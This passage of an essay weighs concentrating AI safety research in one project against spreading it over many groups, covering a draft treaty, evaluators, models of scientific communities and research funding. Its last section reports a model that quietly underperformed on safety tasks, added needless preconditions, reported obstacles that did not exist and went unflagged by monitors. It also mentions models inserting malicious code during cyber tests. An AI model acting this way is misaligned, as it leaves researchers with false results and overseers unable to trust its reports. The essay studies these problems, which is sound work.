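CERN is an odd model for keeping knowledge in a few hands, however. It centralises expensive machines, but its founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. It also had two separate teams, with different detectors, search for the Higgs boson so that each could check the other's findings. An AI project could use separate teams in the same way, but it could hardly publish everything if its discoveries would let outsiders build the same systems.

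Putting everything in one project also makes its mistakes more serious, since there would be no rival with a different method to notice them. The governments in charge might disagree about what the AI is for, or one of them might take it over.

### The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team want to stop the most dangerous work altogether. They argue that an international body would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. They would consider a globally monitored project only later, as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

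Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, which it released in January 2025.

A limit on computing alone would not last, which is why the treaty also covers research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. There is a hundredfold gap between the two thresholds, and 3 multiplied by itself a little over four times makes 100. So within about four years, a developer could reach the capability of a forbidden run with a run too small to need approval. To prevent this, the treaty would restrict research into:

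- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training AI on scattered computers outside monitored sites
- better AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them.

An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

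According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty doesn't ban safety research as such, and the technical body could approve training runs for narrow safety purposes. But a researcher whose safety method also made models more capable might need permission to develop it, and might never be able to publish it. The body could also test new models, and would keep the details secret unless its head thought releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. A few officials would hold much of the evidence about whether the restrictions were still necessary.

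Enforcement would involve interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and accept that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice.

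American law provides a precedent. Since 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. But AI researchers are used to putting their work online, and nuclear researchers never were. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane followed several voluntary attempts to make AI researchers more careful about what they shared, including the staged release of GPT-2, and found minor successes, slow progress and resistance from the field. A law restricting what they share would be harder to ignore, but it would face the same resistance.

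Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but much less persuasive to anyone who thinks it is decades away. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Even if it did, the treaty would gain time for safety research, and governments would still have to decide how many people should do it.

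### Keeping the strongest models inside

Without a treaty, safety research may become concentrated because labs stop releasing their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a less drastic option of offering the models only through limited business and scientific applications.

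Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release for fear of hacking, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. But a company spokesperson told reporters in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased.

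Kokotajlo warned about this situation in 2025. He expected a company that built AGI to hide it for months, fearing that the public would object, rivals would speed up or the government would shut the project down. Meanwhile the company would use it to build a stronger AI. Only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a handful of executives and officials would choose which of their warnings to act on. If the AI had a flaw that led it to deceive its makers, one missed warning could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

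He also worried about what would happen if the AI obeyed. The people in charge would have extraordinary power over everyone else, and even well-meaning ones might be tempted to misuse it. For example, they might ask the AI to help them avoid prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn what was happening even if the American public did not. He may be right about the motive to race, but technical details can still help rivals move faster, which is why Anthropic cut such details from METR's report.

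His proposal doesn't require publishing such details. Companies would keep their code and model weights private but publish their internal models' test scores and their arguments that those models are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. The access would also create 10,000 more opportunities to misuse a model or copy its abilities through distillation, which is a serious problem if the model is good at hacking. A company could reduce that risk by starting with a few hundred researchers and supervising them closely.

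### Evaluators inside the labs

A more cautious answer is to embed evaluators in each lab, as in Dario Amodei's pacing plan. This would add critics without adding many people who could leak. In the earlier example, adding ten evaluators to a group of twenty would lower the chance of keeping a secret for a year from about 82 to 74 per cent.

Outsiders with access do find things, as METR did when it checked Anthropic's risk report against private data. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

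However, evaluators mainly check what a lab has done. METR's temporary access was enough to test Anthropic's claims about itself, but not to develop a different approach to alignment. Evaluators may also share the lab staff's blind spots, since they come from the same small field. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators also face the same technical limits as the staff. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that auditing models for alignment is "starting to get really hard". If a model can hide its intentions from the people who trained it, outside evaluators with the same tools will probably miss them too.

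Evaluators do even less about concentrated power unless they have some authority of their own. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Those companies cannot send an inspector away for finding a problem, but a lab can do that to an AI evaluator who works under a voluntary agreement, and it can decide how much of the evidence to publish. To answer Kokotajlo's objection, evaluators would need a legal right to stay and to take their warnings and evidence to someone outside the company who could act on them.

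## What is the case for spreading safety research over many groups?

Supporters of spreading safety research want many groups to try different approaches because nobody knows yet which will work. Evaluators inside a lab mostly check an approach that its staff have already chosen, so if that approach is wrong, somebody else has to be working on a different one.

### Five attempts and a shared assumption

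Suppose five groups each try a different approach to making advanced AI safe, and each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent. A single project that took all the money would need about a 67 per cent chance of success to do as well.

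Now suppose that all five approaches rest on the same assumption, for example that people can tell an AI's good work from its bad work, and that this assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Each approach has a 40 per cent chance of working if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so each still has a 20 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46 per cent.

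| Number of approaches | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

When the groups share the assumption, adding more of them soon stops helping, because half the time they all fail together. Adding a different approach helps more. If one of the five groups switched to an approach that doesn't need the assumption, the chance that at least one group succeeds would rise from 46 to 49 per cent, even if the new approach had only a 10 per cent chance of working. Doubling the number of groups would raise it only slightly more.

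A working approach also helps only if experts recognise that it works and developers adopt it. If, for example, experts recognise it 70 per cent of the time and developers then adopt it 60 per cent of the time, the chance of success falls from 67 to 28 per cent for five independent approaches, and from 46 to 19 per cent for five that share the assumption.

### Which techniques might fail together?

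Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much existing alignment techniques have in common. They treat the techniques as layers of protection on one AI system. If a system relies on a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. But if they always failed together, the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent, ten times higher than with the single technique.

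They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers refuse to pay the safety cost.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AIs collude against the people supervising them.
- Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment).
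- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- A model draws the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves badly in new situations (bad generalisation).

| Technique | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People compare a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | High capability, faked behaviour, emergent misalignment, work that is hard to judge, bad generalisation |
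| AI feedback | Another AI does the judging, following principles that people wrote | All of the above, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same as for AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | High capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, work that is hard to judge, bad generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and change it | Faked behaviour, bad generalisation |
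| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | A high safety cost, and possibly high capability or collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from their combined work | A high safety cost, faked behaviour, collusion, bad generalisation |

The first three techniques share nearly all their weaknesses, because each adjusts the same kind of pretrained network and relies on someone to judge its work. They are also the cheapest, so a lab could use all three and get much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one weakness, bad generalisation. But they knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that anyone had trained with debate.

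The analysis is exploratory, as they acknowledge. They reasoned about each technique instead of testing it, and a list of weaknesses doesn't show how likely each one is. They also rank iterated amplification among the most promising techniques, even though they suggest its AIs might deceive people or collude. Still, their practical advice is sensible. They say funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others. They would also keep some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if, say, models start resisting shutdown.

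Private labs are unlikely to pay for the expensive techniques, so Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded projects. Canada and Germany have since done something like this by funding LawZero, Bengio's non-profit.

### How many people should work on the second-best idea?

Researchers who follow the evidence can all end up working on the same thing. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment shifts the balance of evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 in favour of Lavoisier. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but a small change in the evidence has moved all of the community's effort from one theory to the other.

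Continental drift is a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea anyway, and Kitcher thinks science benefited. Geologists now accept that the continents move.

Kitcher also worked out when a community should split up. Suppose *N* teams want to solve a problem and can use either of two methods, only one of which can succeed. If *n* teams use a method, its chance of success is *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly extra teams help. Early teams add a lot and later ones add less. The best number to put on the more promising method is

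*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Suppose there are ten teams, *k* is 0.3, and the two methods have a 60 and a 20 per cent chance of success with unlimited effort. The formula gives 6.8, so about seven teams should use the better method and three the worse one. That gives a 65 per cent chance of success, compared with 57 per cent if all ten use the better method. With only three teams, all of them should use the better method.

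The answer changes if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. In Kitcher's version of this case, the whole community should work on the better method if it would still benefit from more people after everyone had joined. Nate Soares's argument that new concepts come from small, close communities also implies a critical mass, but a fairly small one. If a method needs fifteen people in one building, a field of several hundred still has plenty of researchers for other methods.

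Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. This is reasonable for his example, the structure of a molecule, but doubtful for alignment. A model that has only learned to appear well behaved may pass the same tests as one that has learned to behave well. If so, dividing the researchers well makes it more likely that someone finds a correct answer, but it does not ensure that anyone can tell which answer is correct.

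### Can researchers talk to each other too much?

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a finding that, under some conditions, scientists who hear less about each other's work are more likely to reach the truth. This at first seems to support secrecy.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain Zollman's model with doctors who are choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work 50 per cent of the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The model then runs in rounds:

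1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50 per cent confident give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and their neighbours' results, and updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.
4. The rounds continue until every doctor has given up on the new drug, or all of them are nearly certain that it is better.

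The new drug is better, but it often looks worse because it cures fewer than 500 people in nearly half of all batches of 1,000. Suppose one doctor's batch has 485 cures, which is ordinary bad luck. By Bayes' rule, that result alone lowers a doctor's confidence in the new drug from 52 to 49 per cent, enough to make them drop it. If every doctor sees the result, all the mildly hopeful ones may drop the drug at once. If everyone gives up, nobody collects any more data on it, and the mistake becomes permanent. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours, only three doctors see the result and the others carry on testing.

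Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many other settings and found that the benefit of the ring mostly disappeared. With ten doctors, it was gone once the new drug worked at least 52.5 per cent of the time. It also shrank when there were more doctors or each doctor treated more patients per round. With 100 doctors, the ring always reached the truth but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group reached it 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average.

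They also point out that it would be odd to give researchers less data when data are scarce. It would be better to have a few stubborn people who keep testing the unpopular option, or to demand more evidence before anyone drops it. In a related model where some participants are biased and want to persuade the others, well-connected groups do better. That seems relevant to AI safety research, where several of the largest participants sell the product they are studying.

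Zollman has largely accepted the correction, writing in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that diverse approaches help with hard problems and make little difference to easy ones. Several laboratory experiments on searching for the best of many options have also found that limiting information can help a group. But limiting it slows agreement and can split a community into hostile camps. Zollman adds that exploring an unpopular option is a public good, so too few people may volunteer, because the explorer bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

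Alignment is a hard problem that a fairly small field works on, so it may be one of the cases where the effect is real. But a method that takes a hundred times as long is of little use if powerful AI arrives first. Paying some researchers to pursue unpopular ideas would keep those ideas under study without hiding anyone's results. The model also doesn't support keeping research in one or two closed groups. The ring works because some members keep testing after others have given up, and a single closed group that gives up too early has nobody to correct it.

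### Paying for many groups

The British government has tried spreading research funding over many groups on a moderate scale. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60.

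The three projects it chose to describe differ from each other. LawZero is working on part of its Scientist AI. A group led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT is applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI, and studying what happens if an AI deliberately forgets things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

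According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing and advice from the institute's researchers. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a separate programme that gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect infrastructure and other systems that society depends on.

It is too early to say whether any of this has worked. The institute's announcements describe what the researchers plan to do, and most of the projects are less than a year old. The funding is also modest. The average of about £450,000 per project pays for a few people for a couple of years, and the whole fund is much smaller than what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. Groups that hire people for a difficult line of research need to know whether they can still pay them in three years, but the funding isn't steady. In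 February UK AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

One institute also chose all 60 projects, with the help of expert reviewers and a moderation board. If those experts share a blind spot, the selection probably reflects it. Several smaller funders with different tastes might choose worse projects on average but be less likely to all make the same mistakes.

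### Sharing some things and not others

Involving more groups also means more people could leak dangerous findings or use them to build stronger models. But a lab can involve outsiders in safety research without giving them everything. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a compromise between openness and secrecy, based partly on Bostrom's analysis of what developers should share. The proposal separates strategic information, such as a lab's goals and forecasts, from technical information, which it divides further.

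In this plan, developers would share papers and data, which researchers need most and would find hard to turn back into a working system. They would never release all the code needed to run an AGI. They could publish the part that defines the AI's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them, so that the public could judge the goals without being able to build the AI. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to write joint guidelines, but admitted that outsiders would struggle to check whether anyone followed them.

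The plan's basic idea has held up better than its details. Sharing research as papers gives less protection than it used to, since hobbyists quickly turned the published finding about refusals into software that removes them. And nobody can publish a modern language model's goals as code, because the model gets them from training. Labs can publish the written principles they train a model to follow, but the model may have learned something other than what the developer hoped for. For each project, though, a lab can still ask what an outside group needs, which is often access to a model and seldom the method for making it.

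### Does taking part change developers' minds?

Spreading safety research over many groups might also make developers more likely to adopt an approach that works, which is the last step in the arithmetic. An engineer who has caught their own model cheating may take the danger more seriously than one who has read an outsider's essay about it. Colleagues are also more likely to listen to one of their own, as other biologists listened to Paul Berg.

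With five independent approaches, increasing the chance of adoption from 60 to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance of success from 28 to 42 per cent. Doubling the number of approaches to ten would raise it only to 37 per cent.

The labs have taken some steps toward spreading safety research. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour, and explained that such tests have too many possible designs for one team to explore alone. Each lab in such an exchange needs staff who understand the other lab's concerns well enough to test for them.

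There is little direct evidence that taking part in safety research changes minds. Field's survey linked familiarity with caution but could not show whether one caused the other. A good test would randomly assign some engineers to safety work and compare their later decisions with those of their colleagues. No lab is known to have done this.

Labs can also influence safety researchers. Tomek Korbak, who had led the request to keep models' reasoning readable, defended Astra after joining OpenAI. He may well have been right, but people who depend on a lab for their salary or for access to its models have reasons to view its choices favorably. The Alignment Project avoids some of this influence by paying people outside the labs, but for the same reason it will probably do less to persuade the people inside them.

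### More groups, weaker ideas

A field that grows quickly may run out of good ideas before it runs out of money. Suppose funders support twenty approaches that each have a 5 per cent chance of working, instead of five that each have a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one works falls only slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent.

However, it becomes much harder to know which approach works. Suppose a test approves 90 per cent of the approaches that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. Of the five stronger approaches, about 69 per cent of those that pass will work. Of the twenty weaker ones, about 32 per cent of those that pass will work, so a developer who trusts the test will adopt a useless approach about two times in three. Funding more groups therefore makes sense only if somebody also pays for better tests. Strict selection also helps. UK AISI, for example, turned down more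 than nine in ten applicants.

Duplicated effort is less of a problem than it sounds. Five groups that take the same approach to the same discovery do waste money, since later groups add little in Kitcher's model. But a second group that repeats a surprising experiment may find that the first one made a mistake. Most of the waste comes from groups repeating each other's unpublished failures. That is an argument for sharing negative results, few of which would help anyone build a stronger AI model.

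### When every group uses the same model

Groups that look independent can still depend on the same tool. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that staff first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before OpenAI released the model. Astra was adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

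OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety versions and 16 per cent in the others. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

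Open refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI left out the cases in which Astra refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. Leaving out those in which it decided in its chain of thought to hold back only reduced the gap to 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every case in which the chain of thought contained even a brief ethical doubt. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from nearly zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and that one of the automated graders used in training had favoured quiet underperformance in some tests. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

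Astra was probably being overcautious. Much safety research involves things that a well-behaved model should normally avoid, such as training another model to evade a monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan, though it could not rule out motives that the chain of thought didn't show. Neel Nanda, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, replied to the overcaution explanation that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

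The false result matters more to a researcher than the motive behind it. Suppose a safety method works, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI model helping with the experiment will quietly spoil the test. If five groups test the method with five unrelated models, the chance that all of them wrongly reject it is about 0.2 per cent. If they all use the same model, and it spoils either every test or none, the chance is 30 per cent. Five reports of the same failure would also look like strong evidence against the method, so researchers might never try it again.

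Astra itself is less dangerous than these numbers imply. In OpenAI's records, the model explicitly decided to hold back without saying so in only 0.25 per cent of safety requests, compared with 0.11 per cent of capability requests. The records probably undercount this behaviour, because most of the gap in the experiment came from cases with no such decision on record. Nobody knows how often this has affected groups outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes a MIRI employee who complained in September that Astra put subtle mistakes into MIRI's work but not into a youth arts project, though this is one user's anecdote. Outside groups would have particular trouble noticing the behaviour, since OpenAI's monitors did not flag it even with access to the chain of thought.

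OpenAI found the problem partly because its staff could use another model. One project, on testing whether models sabotage their work, had made no progress with Astra for days and moved quickly once the researchers switched. Other groups could find such problems by repeating important experiments with a model from a different company and checking some of the failures by hand. Funders could require this for results that would end a line of research. It would not catch every shared fault, because rival labs train their models in similar ways and might produce the same overcaution.
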